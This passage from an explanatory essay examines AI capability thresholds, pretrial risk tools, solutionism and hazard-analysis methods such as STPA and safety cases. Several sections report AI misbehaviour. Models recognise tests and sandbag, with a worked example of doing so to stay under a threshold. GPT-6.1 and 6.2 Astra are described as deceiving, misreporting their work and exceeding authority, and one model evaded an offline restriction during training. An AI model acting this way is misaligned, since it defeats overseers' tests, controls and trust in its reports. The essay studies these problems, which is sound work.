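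Anthropic's argument for the change is reasonable. The threshold is supposed to detect self-reinforcing progress, and if AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, the overall rate of progress may stay steady. But the new wording took effect on 8 July, and the next risk report covered models from 15 July. When a company rewrites a threshold it is close to reaching, outsiders can't easily tell whether the new definition is better or just convenient.

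METR's findings showed that applying a capability threshold still required much interpretation. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded that the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed.

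The estimate is almost exactly at the threshold, and its range extends far to both sides. Even a more precise estimate might not show whether the threshold has been crossed, because Anthropic's text can support two different comparisons. Suppose progress rose from 10 points a year to 20 and AI caused 60% of the increase. The new rate is twice the old one, but only about 1.4 times the 14 points a year there would be without AI's contribution.

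Readers cannot check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details would help other developers speed up. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own account of where it stands under the policy.

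### When a model recognises the test

Defendants may change their answers when they know that a court is scoring them, and AI models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported in 2025 that models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. The models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of the test, so a test could make them look better behaved than they would be in ordinary use.

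That research was about propensities, but awareness could also distort measurements of ability. Deliberately doing badly on a test is called sandbagging. Suppose a model can complete 60% of a set of dangerous tasks, but recognises 30% of them as tests and fails those on purpose. It will score 42%. If the developer set the threshold at 50%, the model will appear safely below it.

On Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's definition, the ability hasn't changed, because the model would still succeed in 60% of cases if it tried, but the test no longer measures it. A low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than a high score is that it has one, because a model cannot easily pass a hard test by accident but can fail for many reasons other than inability, including a poor harness, a badly worded prompt or sandbagging.

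Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes. It also describes sandbagging as a possible route to catastrophe, but concludes that the company's safeguards would probably prevent the harm. The difficulty may grow as models improve, since more capable models are probably better at telling tests from real work.

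### What happened to the promise to pause

Thresholds have also changed the companies that adopted them. Anthropic reports that its policy led it to develop better software for blocking dangerous exchanges, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version. Anthropic wanted these ripple effects. A less welcome one was that a promise to stop at a certain capability level became harder to keep as models approached that level.

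The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model only if its abilities were far enough below the next threshold or the required safeguards were in place. If Anthropic could not apply the safeguards immediately, it had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. The February 2026 rewrite dropped the general promise to hold back. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would determine the pace of development and the world might be less safe. It also cited its ambiguous thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and the need for safeguards on future models that no company could achieve alone.

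Its current promises to delay apply only to models past the threshold for automated research, and they depend on its competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | To delay until its own measures are at least as good |
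| A competitor with such a model has weak safety measures | No delay, though it "would strongly consider pausing" |

The last row describes the kind of race that led Anthropic to rewrite the policy. The company could have to stop in one market but not in another, even if its model had the same abilities in both. Anthropic's reasoning about the whole industry looks beyond the model, as Selbst and colleagues urge, but in this case it led to a weaker promise. Looking beyond the model can lead to a stronger or a weaker promise, because a company that considers its surroundings will find reasons for both more and less caution.

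In November 2026, Anthropic adopted a rule that doesn't depend on a model's measured abilities. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company will wait 14 days before it uses any new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days for the industry, and said Anthropic might lengthen its own wait over time. Anyone with access to the company's records could check whether it had waited 14 days, which is much easier than deciding whether AI has doubled the rate of progress. The drawback is that the wait is the same for a model barely better than the last and for one far more dangerous.

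### Thresholds as early warnings

Defenders of thresholds can accept nearly all of this and reply that a threshold is meant to work like a smoke alarm, which is useful even though both burnt toast and house fires set it off. On this view, METR's judgement that Anthropic's models might have crossed a threshold while posing little risk does not count against thresholds, because a warning that came only once the risk was high would leave too little time to build safeguards.

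Uncertainty about context can be a reason for caution. Before release, a developer doesn't know how many people will attempt an attack, or whether a hospital will install its security fixes. Under the rule for flagging defendants, a developer who considers leaving a dangerous model unprotected 50 times as bad as protecting a harmless one should add safeguards whenever the chance of danger exceeds about 2%. Anthropic roughly followed this rule when it applied its stricter safeguards because it could not tell whether its models had crossed the capability threshold.

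This is a good defence of acting on a high estimate of ability. It does not show that a model below every threshold is safe, because the test may have missed the ability or the harm may come from something no threshold covers. The defence also works best for precautions that do little harm if they prove unnecessary. A filter that occasionally blocks a biology student may be worth having at a 2% chance of danger, but a pause that delays medical research for a year does much more harm if the model turns out to be harmless, so the developer needs better evidence for it.

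That evidence has to convince people outside the company before they will act too. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other developers and governments to require safeguards, and it concedes that this mostly did not happen. It was unsure whether its models had crossed the threshold, which was enough reason to protect its own products but a weak argument for asking others to do the same.

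## When is it better not to build or release a model?

It is better not to build a model when a simpler policy would do more good, or when a mistake would be serious and nobody can test for it first. A designer who starts with the model can miss both cases. She may improve the model by widening her analysis to include the judge, then the court, then the county's rules, but she still assumes that there will be a model. This is the solutionism trap, and a designer could fall into it even if she avoided the other four traps.

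### Two reasons not to build

Selbst and colleagues describe two situations in which no amount of modelling will help. In the first, people disagree about what is fair or keep changing their minds, but the programmer has to settle on one definition, which then becomes hard to change ("code calcifies"). In the second, the setting is so complex that modelling it properly would take an impossible amount of information. For example, a designer might need to know how local politics will change, or whether "failure to appear" in a particular county mostly reflects poverty. A rough approximation is then as likely to make things worse as better.

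Both conditions are too broad. Fairness is contested in almost every court, with or without a tool. The first condition is the strongest reason to reject a tool when the tool would be hard to revise. A county can change a cut-off in an afternoon, but it may need years and a new contract to replace a tool whose design depends on one definition of fairness.

The second condition gives too little weight to experiments. Researchers can learn how judges respond to a tool by running a trial, as they did in Dane County and Utah, without modeling the whole courthouse. A trial helps much less if the harm is irreversible or takes years to appear.

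Beyond its two conditions, the 2019 paper advises researchers to compare a proposed risk tool with the existing human process and with policies that would make the tool unnecessary. A tool can be worse than these alternatives even where everyone agrees about fairness and the court is easy to model. Sometimes the designer has no choice because a law requires the tool, as Pennsylvania's does for sentencing.

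### Predicting missed hearings or preventing them

Pretrial tools predict who will miss court. A county could instead try to get more people to come.

Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020) tested two ways of doing this in New York City, in *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court*. Police give people a summons for minor offences such as drinking in public, and the court issues an arrest warrant if they don't appear on the date. The city redesigned the summons form to make the date, the place and the consequences of missing court easier to find. The researchers compared summonses from just before and just after officers switched forms, and found that the new form reduced missed appearances by 13%. In a randomized experiment, text messages reduced them by 21%. The researchers estimate that the changes led to 30,000 fewer arrest warrants over three years.

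They also ran laboratory experiments on why courts don't do this more often. Laypeople were more likely than criminal justice professionals to think that people miss court on purpose, and this belief made them favor reminders less and punishment more. A risk score could encourage the same belief, because it presents a missed hearing as a fact about the defendant rather than the form.

In the invented court described earlier, 200 of 1,000 released defendants miss their hearings. The tool flags 120 of them and 200 others who would have attended. If text messages worked as well there as in New York, the two policies would compare as follows.

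| | Missed hearings prevented | People jailed |
|---|---|---|
| Jail everyone the tool flags | 120 | 320 |
| Send everyone a text message | 42 | 0 |

Jailing prevents almost three times as many missed hearings, but few people would think that 78 extra appearances justify jailing 320 people. The messages also make the tool less useful. If 158 people miss court instead of 200 and the tool's error rates stay the same, its precision falls from 37.5% to about 31%.

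People summoned for minor offences are not typical of the defendants whom judges consider jailing. A text message will help someone who forgot the court date, but not someone who has decided to flee a long prison sentence. Prediction may also be worth having when help is expensive. A county can text everybody, but if it can pay for only 50 rides to court, predicting who needs one could help it decide who gets them.

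Reminders are themselves a technology, so this example doesn't quite fit the trap's name. What the county avoids is a prediction about each person.

### Illinois without cash bail

A larger reform can remove the decision that a tool was meant to inform. In September 2023, Illinois became the first state to abolish cash bail completely. Judges there no longer set bail amounts, so they don't need a score to help them do it. The law presumes that defendants will go free before trial. To keep someone in jail, a prosecutor must usually ask for a hearing and show by clear and convincing evidence that the person is dangerous or likely to flee.

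Researchers at Loyola University Chicago reported that in the law's first year, jail populations fell by about 14% in Cook County and other urban counties and by about 25% in rural ones. Courts issued warrants for missed hearings in about 15% of cases, compared with 17% before the law. These figures show no sign of the large increase in missed hearings that critics had predicted once defendants had no money at stake. But this is a before-and-after comparison, and other things that affect jail populations, such as the number of arrests, also changed.

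A judge at a detention hearing in Illinois still has to estimate what the defendant will do, and the law lets her consult a risk tool as long as it is not her only reason for detaining someone. But the reform reduced the number of people about whom courts must make such a prediction, and it put the burden of proof on the state. This is close to the presumption of release that Selbst and colleagues had suggested for people charged with non-violent crimes.

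### The case for a better predictor

The best evidence against declining to build a model comes from a simulation in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). Jon Kleinberg, who also co-wrote one of the impossibility proofs, worked with Himabindu Lakkaraju and others to train a model on hundreds of thousands of New York City cases and estimate what would have happened if it had chosen which defendants to release.

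They estimated that using the model could cut crime by up to 24.7% without changing the number of people jailed, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" here means missing court, because New York law required judges to consider only the risk of flight. The model could achieve such gains while reducing racial disparities in who is jailed.

The judges could have made much better decisions. They released almost half of the 1% of defendants whom the model ranked as riskiest, and more than half of those released missed court.

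Part of the analysis addresses the selective labels problem by comparing strict and lenient judges who hear similar cases. In an invented example, a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them miss court. A strict judge releases 80 of another 100, and 14 miss court. The researcher takes the lenient judge's 90 and counts the ten with the highest model scores as jailed. If seven of those ten missed court, that leaves 80 people released and 11 missed hearings, three fewer than under the strict judge. The researcher can calculate this because the lenient judge released all 90, so she knows which of them missed court.

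This method can only estimate the effect of jailing more people. To estimate what would happen if the model released someone a judge had jailed, the team had to assume that the person would behave like released defendants with a similar record. Judges may have jailed some people for good reasons that aren't in the record, such as a threat made in the courtroom. The more often they did, the smaller the real gain would be.

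The simulation also assumes that the court always follows the model. Real judges often depart from the advice, as they did in Dane County. A court might therefore get the large gains by handing the decision over to the model, which American states have avoided, but it should not expect gains that large from giving judges a score.

Even so, the study supports a serious objection to the charge of solutionism. A county that declines to build a tool keeps its current court, in which judges jail some people who are safer than others they release. Selbst and colleagues accept that human judgements about release are open to bias. Someone who demands evidence that a new tool works well, but not that the judges do, is favouring the existing system.

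### What would settle a particular case?

Neither the New York simulation, which compares a model with judges, nor the reminder study tests both models and reminders. A county deciding what to do needs to test both in the same experiment, which it could do by randomly assigning weeks of hearings to four conditions. Assigning weeks is probably better than assigning individual defendants, since a judge who sees scores in the morning may decide differently in the afternoon. The results below are invented.

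| Per 1,000 defendants | Jailed | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 300 | 100 |
| Text messages | 300 | 80 |
| Risk tool | 270 | 102 |
| Both | 270 | 82 |

In this county, the messages account for all of the improvement in attendance, so an official should not buy the tool to reduce missed hearings. If she wants a smaller jail, she has a reason to consider it, but she should also compare it with releasing everyone accused of a minor offence.

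The experiment would have to run for several years, because judges' first response to a tool may fade, as it did in Kentucky. The results should also include jail time and missed hearings for each racial group. The county still could not learn from these results how many missed hearings are worth one person's freedom. If residents disagree deeply about that, the first of the two conditions applies, and they need a public decision before anyone writes code.

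### Does AI safety ever choose not to build?

Kroll and colleagues accuse AI safety research of solutionism. They write that the field treats problems with technology as needing more or better technology, such as improved models, extra benchmarks and filters. It assumes that it can solve these problems permanently, whereas safety engineers expect to manage and repair a system for as long as it runs. These engineers would rather design a system so that the hazard doesn't exist. For example, a company could give an AI agent no way to make payments, instead of adding a second model to check its payments for fraud.

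If Silva and Oduro's count is roughly right, this fairly describes most published research in the field, but not everyone who worries about AI safety. In 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) called for a ban on developing AI far more capable than people until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Public support is a political requirement that no technical result could meet.

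*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic also called for slower development. Their companies were still building larger models at the time, so the call alone is weak evidence that developers will ever decide against building or releasing a model of their own.

In 2021, Andrus and colleagues noted that fair machine learning researchers had become more willing to discuss uses they would rather prevent altogether, such as police facial recognition. They wanted all technical researchers to ask why they were working on some problems and not others. People calling for a pause raise a similar question about AI as a whole, though mostly because they worry about possible catastrophes and less because a simpler policy would do the same job.

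### The release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done. It also went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model used external tools when this was unsafe.

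The same model had also improved on what OpenAI calls laziness, the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its authority. A model that works harder to finish a task may also be more likely to ignore a limit that stands in its way.

This decision counts against a strong version of the solutionism charge. OpenAI's staff started from a technology and tested the model itself, yet they still asked whether to release it. They did not need to know who would use the model or for what, because few users in any setting want a false report of what it did. The choice was also easier than a county's. Users still had the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which had done better on honesty and on staying within its authority, so while they waited they mainly went without some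 added persistence.

But OpenAI had already built the model and declined only to release it. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that the company planned to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions of GPT-6. On 17 November, seven weeks after the announcement, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's safety report on the new model. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when it reported on its work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly for a similar fault. The new model also showed more signs of recognising tests, which makes its good results less reassuring. All these comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, so they do not show how much OpenAI had improved on GPT-6.1.

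Holding back a release also doesn't prevent harm during development, when an AI agent can already act. On 20 September, a different, unreleased OpenAI model got around a restriction meant to keep it offline during training and contacted a public chatbot. According to Mint, OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. For such systems, the important decision may be whether to start training, and under what conditions.

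OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company resumed training only after cutting off the models' internet access. Removing the connection is closer to what Kroll and colleagues recommend than adding another monitor, provided that it works, but OpenAI had also meant the model in the September incident to be offline.

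## What remedies are proposed, and is there evidence that they work?

The main remedies involve studying more than the model before calling it fair or safe. Some help researchers notice hazards that tests of the model alone would probably miss. Evidence that the remedies reduce injuries or wrongful detentions is much weaker, because most studies count hazards without tracking what happens to people afterwards.

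### Five questions for designers

Selbst and colleagues suggest that designers consider the traps in roughly the reverse of their usual order. Before creating a technical solution, a designer would ask:

1. Does the situation call for a technical solution at all? (solutionism)
2. Will people respond to it predictably, so that it still addresses the same problem once they use it? (ripple effect)
3. Can it handle what people mean by fairness, including fair procedure, context and room for disagreement? (formalism)
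4. Does it suit the place where people will use it? (portability)
5. Does the analysis include the people, as well as the data, that determine whether the result is fair? (framing)

This order can save a lot of work. A designer who starts with framing might study a county's judges for a year before learning that the county didn't need a tool. But she can't always decide first whether to build one, because a tool's advantage over a simpler policy depends on how judges respond to it. Selbst and colleagues allow for this by asking her to reconsider building the tool if its ripple effects would lead a court away from its goals. She can stop at any point, and if she continues, she should publish what she learned as limitations of her work.

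They also propose a rule that the abstraction boundary should include at least one technical element and one social element, such as an organisation, a regulation or something a person could do. For a pretrial tool, the score and the judge's decision would satisfy the rule.

### The ideas behind the questions

The questions draw on research into how technologies and societies shape each other. The sociologist John Law used the term "heterogeneous engineering" for planning machines and people together. A mobile phone needs a battery and an antenna, but nobody can make a call with it without a network company, a regulator and shared standards. Selbst and colleagues compare a fairness researcher who ignores the court to a company that designs a phone without knowing about any of these.

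The anthropologist Madeleine Akrich studied light bulbs and generators that French engineers had designed for use in West Africa. The equipment failed there because the engineers had assumed different electrical sockets and had not considered how villagers might share a generator or how people paid for electricity. Akrich called such built-in assumptions about users a script. If a designer writes down the script for her tool, another county can check those assumptions before using it.

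The idea of closure comes from Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, who studied how one version of a new technology wins over others. Several versions usually compete at first because different "relevant social groups" want to solve different problems. Closure comes when a group with enough influence considers its own problem solved, even if the winning version isn't the best. A group can also reach closure by redefining the problem to fit a solution it already has, such as by defining fairness as equal error rates.

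Selbst and colleagues therefore want researchers to keep the definition of fairness open until their designs address the concerns of more groups, including the people the tools will score. A court that is already hearing cases can't wait for that, but it can choose a definition for now and make sure the definition can be changed later without replacing the tool.

### A county applies the questions

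Suppose a county wants to buy a pretrial tool to reduce its jail population, and the vendor promises equal false positive rates for Black and white defendants. The findings below are invented, but several of the responses, such as running a pilot and letting lawyers challenge scores, come from Selbst and colleagues.

| Trap | What the county learns | What it does differently |
|---|---|---|
| Solutionism | 40% of the people it jails before trial face minor, non-violent charges | Releases them without a score and considers a tool only for the others |
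| Ripple effect | In a pilot, judges follow advice to detain more often than advice to release | Asks judges to give reasons for rejecting advice to release, and repeats the study every year |
| Formalism | Lawyers cannot see why a client has a high score | Chooses a tool with published points and gives lawyers time to challenge errors |
| Portability | Clerks record a missed hearing when someone arrives 15 minutes late | Corrects the records and recalculates the cut-offs |
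| Framing | The vendor's promise covers scores but not detention | Measures wrongful detention as far as it can, and compares the groups |

The answer to the solutionism question also affects the later ones. Once the county releases everyone facing minor charges, the tool scores only people accused of more serious offences. Their base rate may differ, so the vendor's precision figures may no longer apply.

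Selbst and colleagues illustrate the five questions with a pretrial tool but do not report testing them. The questions are only as useful as the research behind the answers, and an official who had already decided to buy the tool could answer all five in an afternoon. The county would also have no rule for deciding what to do if four answers favoured the tool and one was against it.

### How engineers look for hazards

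System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a more detailed procedure from system safety. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed it from Leveson's theory that accidents result from inadequate control. "Control" here includes anything one part of a system does to constrain or direct another, such as setting a rule or giving instructions or advice.

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts the method to AI. This invented example applies its four steps to a pharmacy chain whose app has a chat assistant for questions about medicines.

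The analysts begin with losses of things people value. A customer could be injured, go without treatment she needs, or lose her privacy. They then name the hazards, which are conditions that could lead to those losses, such as a customer following advice that is unsafe for her. The analysts also set a boundary around what the pharmacy can influence, which includes the app and its pharmacists' duties but not how quickly a customer's kidneys remove a drug.

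Next, they draw the control structure, a diagram of who directs what and what information comes back. The table gives a simple version.

| Controller | Directs | By | Information it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy's safety team | The assistant | Writing its instructions | A weekly sample of chats |
| Assistant | The customer | Giving advice or sending her to a pharmacist | What she types |
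| Pharmacist | The customer | Checking or correcting the advice | What she reports |
| Customer | Her treatment | Taking or skipping a dose | How she feels |

These roles can change. Rismani and colleagues studied a system that warns doctors when a premature baby may have a dangerous infection. The system nominally supports the doctor's decision, but if the hospital requires doctors to act on its warnings, it effectively directs them. The pharmacy's assistant could gain influence in the same way if the company cut its pharmacists' hours and left customers with nobody else to ask.

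In the third step, the analysts ask how each control action could be unsafe. One important action is sending a customer to a pharmacist. Suppose the customer takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and asks about ibuprofen, which increases the risk of bleeding.

| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The assistant does not take it | It gives her the usual ibuprofen dose |
| It takes it in the wrong situation | She is vomiting blood, and it sends her to a pharmacist instead of an emergency department |
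| It takes it too late | It mentions the pharmacist several messages after the dose, when she has closed the app |
| It stops too soon | It tells her to wait for the pharmacist, then gives the dose when she asks again |

Finally, the analysts work out how each unsafe action could happen. The customer might not mention warfarin because she wrongly assumes that her pharmacy's app has access to her prescriptions. An update released after the safety team finished its tests might have made the assistant more likely to answer. Customers might tell pharmacists about bleeding, but the pharmacists might have no way to tell the safety team.

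Each of these scenarios suggests a requirement. The app could ask about other medicines before it gives any dose, the team could repeat its tests after every update, and pharmacists could have a form for reporting problems. According to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), analysts can trace every requirement back to a hazard and a loss. If a manager later wants to remove the question about other medicines to make the app faster, she can look up which injury the question is meant to prevent.

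The new question also creates a record of each customer's medicines, which somebody could steal, so the analysts have to go back to the first step and consider privacy again.

A test of the model would probably miss the warfarin problem. The assistant gave a dose that is correct for most adults, the app displayed it properly, and the customer followed it. A refusal test wouldn't reveal the danger either.

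STPA still requires value judgements. Engineers have traditionally used it for outcomes that everyone agrees are unsafe, such as a plane crash. For the infection warning system, Rismani and colleagues listed injury to the baby as a loss, along with wasted time and damage to the doctor's reputation. The method doesn't determine how much each of these matters, or whether a doctor's reputation should be on the list. A team that chooses the losses without asking patients could still fall into the formalism trap, even though the method is meant to widen its view.

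### Defences outside the model

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor make four recommendations for preventing misuse:

- Put most defences where attacks happen, as email scanners do for phishing. They also think companies can spot misuse more easily by reviewing the hundreds of requests an account has made than by judging each request alone.
- Measure marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools.
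- Use red teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm, as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. The warning gives others time to prepare.
- Have outsiders lead that testing. A developer that finds its model useful for hacking may have no way to fix the problem, so it has a reason not to look very hard.

Research that Narayanan and Kapoor contributed to measured marginal risk and found that models anyone could download added little to the risk of automated discovery of software flaws, but added substantially to the risk of intimate images made without consent. A release policy that is reasonable given one risk can therefore be reckless given another. The result about software flaws describes the models available by early 2024, and researchers have to repeat such studies as models improve.

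Their evidence for monitoring accounts is weaker. They acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had reliable evidence of how well it worked, because developers disclosed so little. They also accept that defences outside the model can burden everyone else. For example, people can no longer treat a realistic video as proof that something happened.

### Three layers of evaluation

Laura Weidinger and colleagues have proposed evaluating AI systems in three layers: the model's capability, its interaction with people, and its wider impact on society. For the pharmacy, the first layer would test whether the assistant's answers are correct, and the second would test whether customers understand and follow them.

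Suppose 98% of answers are correct and 85% of customers who get a correct answer act on it safely. If nobody acts safely on a wrong answer, about 83% of customers take their medicine safely. Raising the model's accuracy to 99.5% would increase this to only about 85%. Clearer wording that helped 95% of customers act safely on a correct answer would increase it to about 93%. A team that tested only the model would see the 2% of wrong answers and so work on the smaller problem.

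Evaluation at the systemic layer would check for effects such as the cut in pharmacists' hours. This layer is the hardest to test before release, because the pharmacy won't make that cut until customers are using the assistant.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965, and aviation, healthcare and other industries now use them. Some AI developers have included safety cases in their safety policies, and the UK's AI Security Institute has published sketches of them.

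Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that the safety cases written by alignment researchers differ greatly from the ones these industries use. An established safety case covers a system from its design until its owners retire it, while safety cases for advanced AI mostly concern the decision to deploy a finished model. Ibrahim Habli is also one of the engineers who distinguished upstream from downstream safety.

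Engineers consider an aircraft engine safe because it was designed carefully throughout and passed its final tests. Feakins and colleagues argue that AI safety cases instead rely mainly on a developer's failure to find serious problems in the finished model.

They also found a gap in the reasoning of one sketch, which went straight from evidence to the claim that a model posed no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. Suppose a model fails all 50 hacking tasks in a test. Those failures support the claim only if the developer also explains why the tasks resemble real attacks and why the model could not have done better with other tools.

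Feakins and colleagues recommend removing hazards where possible, reducing the rest, and recording who accepts the remaining risk. The pharmacy could remove one hazard by not letting the assistant recommend doses. If it considers that too restrictive, it could instead ask customers about their other medicines. A named manager would then accept the risk that some customers will forget to mention one.

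Alignment researchers justify safety cases partly by their long use in nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues' strongest point is that this history is no reason to trust a method that leaves out most of what those industries do. The history also doesn't prove that a fuller safety case would work for AI. Their own sample argument, about weapons and deceptive models, has blanks where the test results would go. They also warn that a badly done safety case can become "paper safety", a document that exists to approve a decision someone has already made.

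Kroll and colleagues similarly criticize the audits and documentation that AI developers already use, calling many of these practices rituals because nobody has validated that they reduce risk.

### Do these methods find more hazards?

In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022), 30 people who worked on the social and ethical risks of AI at six companies gave their first impressions of two safety engineering methods, STPA and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). FMEA lists how each part or step could fail and scores each failure for severity, likelihood and how hard it is to detect.

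The participants liked the structure of both methods. They had trouble deciding where to draw a system's boundary, especially for models with many uses, and they expected companies to adopt the methods slowly. One product manager called them "so far from where our engineering culture is at". Each participant heard about each method for only about five minutes, so the interviews are evidence of what might attract or deter practitioners, not of how well the methods work.

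A year later, many of the same researchers tried both methods on tools that turn text into images. For *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023), they interviewed eight people who developed or evaluated such models and held workshops with 15 artists. They then analysed three stages of the tools' development and use.

| Stage | Failures listed with FMEA | Unsafe actions listed with STPA |
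|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with filters | 14 | 16 |
| Use by an artist | 11 | 9 |

Both lists have 47 items, but STPA revealed some different problems. In one, the team responsible for ethics sends its requirements for the data filter too late for the engineers to use them. Both methods showed that a filter meant to remove foreign words could also delete new English words. Such words often come from marginalised groups, so artists from those groups might find the tool less useful.

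The same researcher led both analyses, so ideas from one may have influenced the other. The researchers meant the lists as illustrations and did not try to make them complete. They also had no comparison group that simply discussed the risks for the same length of time.

Newer studies also report finding additional hazards. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied STPA to a published sketch of how a developer could argue that its AI system is under control. Mylius concluded that it can find causes of accidents that a less structured analysis may miss, and recommended using it alongside capability thresholds and model tests.

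de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, studied a tool that helps Dutch caseworkers decide who qualifies for welfare benefits. The tool applies written rules taken from the law, and legal experts had checked them. The city also describes it in a public register of algorithms.

Eight people from the city government, civil society groups and the ombudsmen's offices that handle complaints against the city helped the researchers map how the tool fits into the welfare system and identify hazards not visible from the register alone. These included wrongly denied benefits, declining performance and people's inability to challenge a wrong decision.

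This is useful evidence that a public description of an algorithm can leave out serious hazards. It is weaker evidence for STPA, because eight knowledgeable people would probably add something to a web page whatever method they used. A fairer test would give two similar groups the same documents and hours, and have only one use STPA. Welfare applicants did not take part, and ombudsmen and civil society groups spoke for them.

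### Do they reduce harm?

A longer list of hazards helps only if someone acts on it. If one pharmacy lists 25 hazards and fixes 20, while another lists 40 and fixes 10, the second has the more thorough analysis, but its customers may well be in more danger.

The studies above report what people thought of the methods or which hazards they found with them, not how many injuries or bad decisions the methods prevented. Rismani and colleagues (2022) cite earlier work for the claim that safety engineering has significantly reduced accidents in aerospace and medical devices. But they note that industries such as cars and medical devices adopted it alongside new regulation and changes within companies. The regulation and company changes may have improved safety as much as hazard analysis did.

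The pharmacy could test the effect on harm directly by randomly assigning customers to the existing app, a version with fixes from an ordinary discussion of risks, or a version with fixes from STPA. Without the ordinary-discussion version, the pharmacy would learn only whether fixing hazards helps, not whether STPA is worth the extra work.

Serious injuries might be too rare to measure. If one conversation in 100,000 led to an injury, the pharmacy would need about 4.7 million conversations per version to have an 80% chance of detecting if the rate halved. But if pharmacists had to correct the assistant's advice in 1% of conversations, it would need only about 4,700 per version to have the same chance of detecting a drop to 0.5%. Corrections are a less direct measure of harm, and they might drop just because pharmacists had stopped checking.

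The evidence is better for some narrower remedies. In a randomised experiment in New York, text messages reduced missed court dates, although sending them involves no analysis of a whole system. Selbst and colleagues also recommend pilot studies. Trials like the one in Dane County have shown how judges respond to a tool, which can't be learned by testing the tool's scores.

### Time and comparison

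A common objection to wider studies is that they take too long. In the study of image tools, the lead researcher spent 10 to 12 hours applying one method to one stage, which is not much for a product that millions of people may use. Gathering the information can take much longer. *From Silos to Systems* drew on monthly meetings with two specialists over eight months to analyse an automatic insulin system. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) attributes STPA's limited use to its cost rather than to any lack of value.

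Language models could do some of the hazard analysis, such as identifying possible unsafe actions and how they might happen. But if the same model gives medication advice and checks that advice for hazards, it may overlook the same danger in both tasks. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* addresses this kind of risk by applying STPA to AI tools that carry out STPA.

The results of wider studies are also hard to compare. One pharmacy's list of 40 hazards and another's list of 25 don't show which app is safer, because the teams may have drawn different boundaries or one may have split the same problem into more items. Refusal rates are much easier to compare if the prompts and the grader stay the same. A developer can use a quick test to check each new version and a wider study to decide how people should use the product. The developer should repeat the wider study when the product's use changes or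 an update gives the model new abilities.

### Who is responsible?

If safety depends on a whole system, everyone involved can blame someone else. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that responsibility becomes "extremely messy" once people accept that developers can't prevent misuse through the model alone. As a first step, they suggest that any company hosting a model should have a duty to monitor and report misuse. Kroll and colleagues think that focusing on components also obscures responsibility, by shifting it to front-line developers and the people who use their products.

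STPA can help assign responsibility for fixes even when several people contributed to the danger, because each unsafe action has a named controller. In the warfarin example, the safety team writes the assistant's instructions, so it could be responsible for adding the question about other medicines. It could also repeat the tests after each update, and the pharmacists' manager could be responsible for reports of bleeding.

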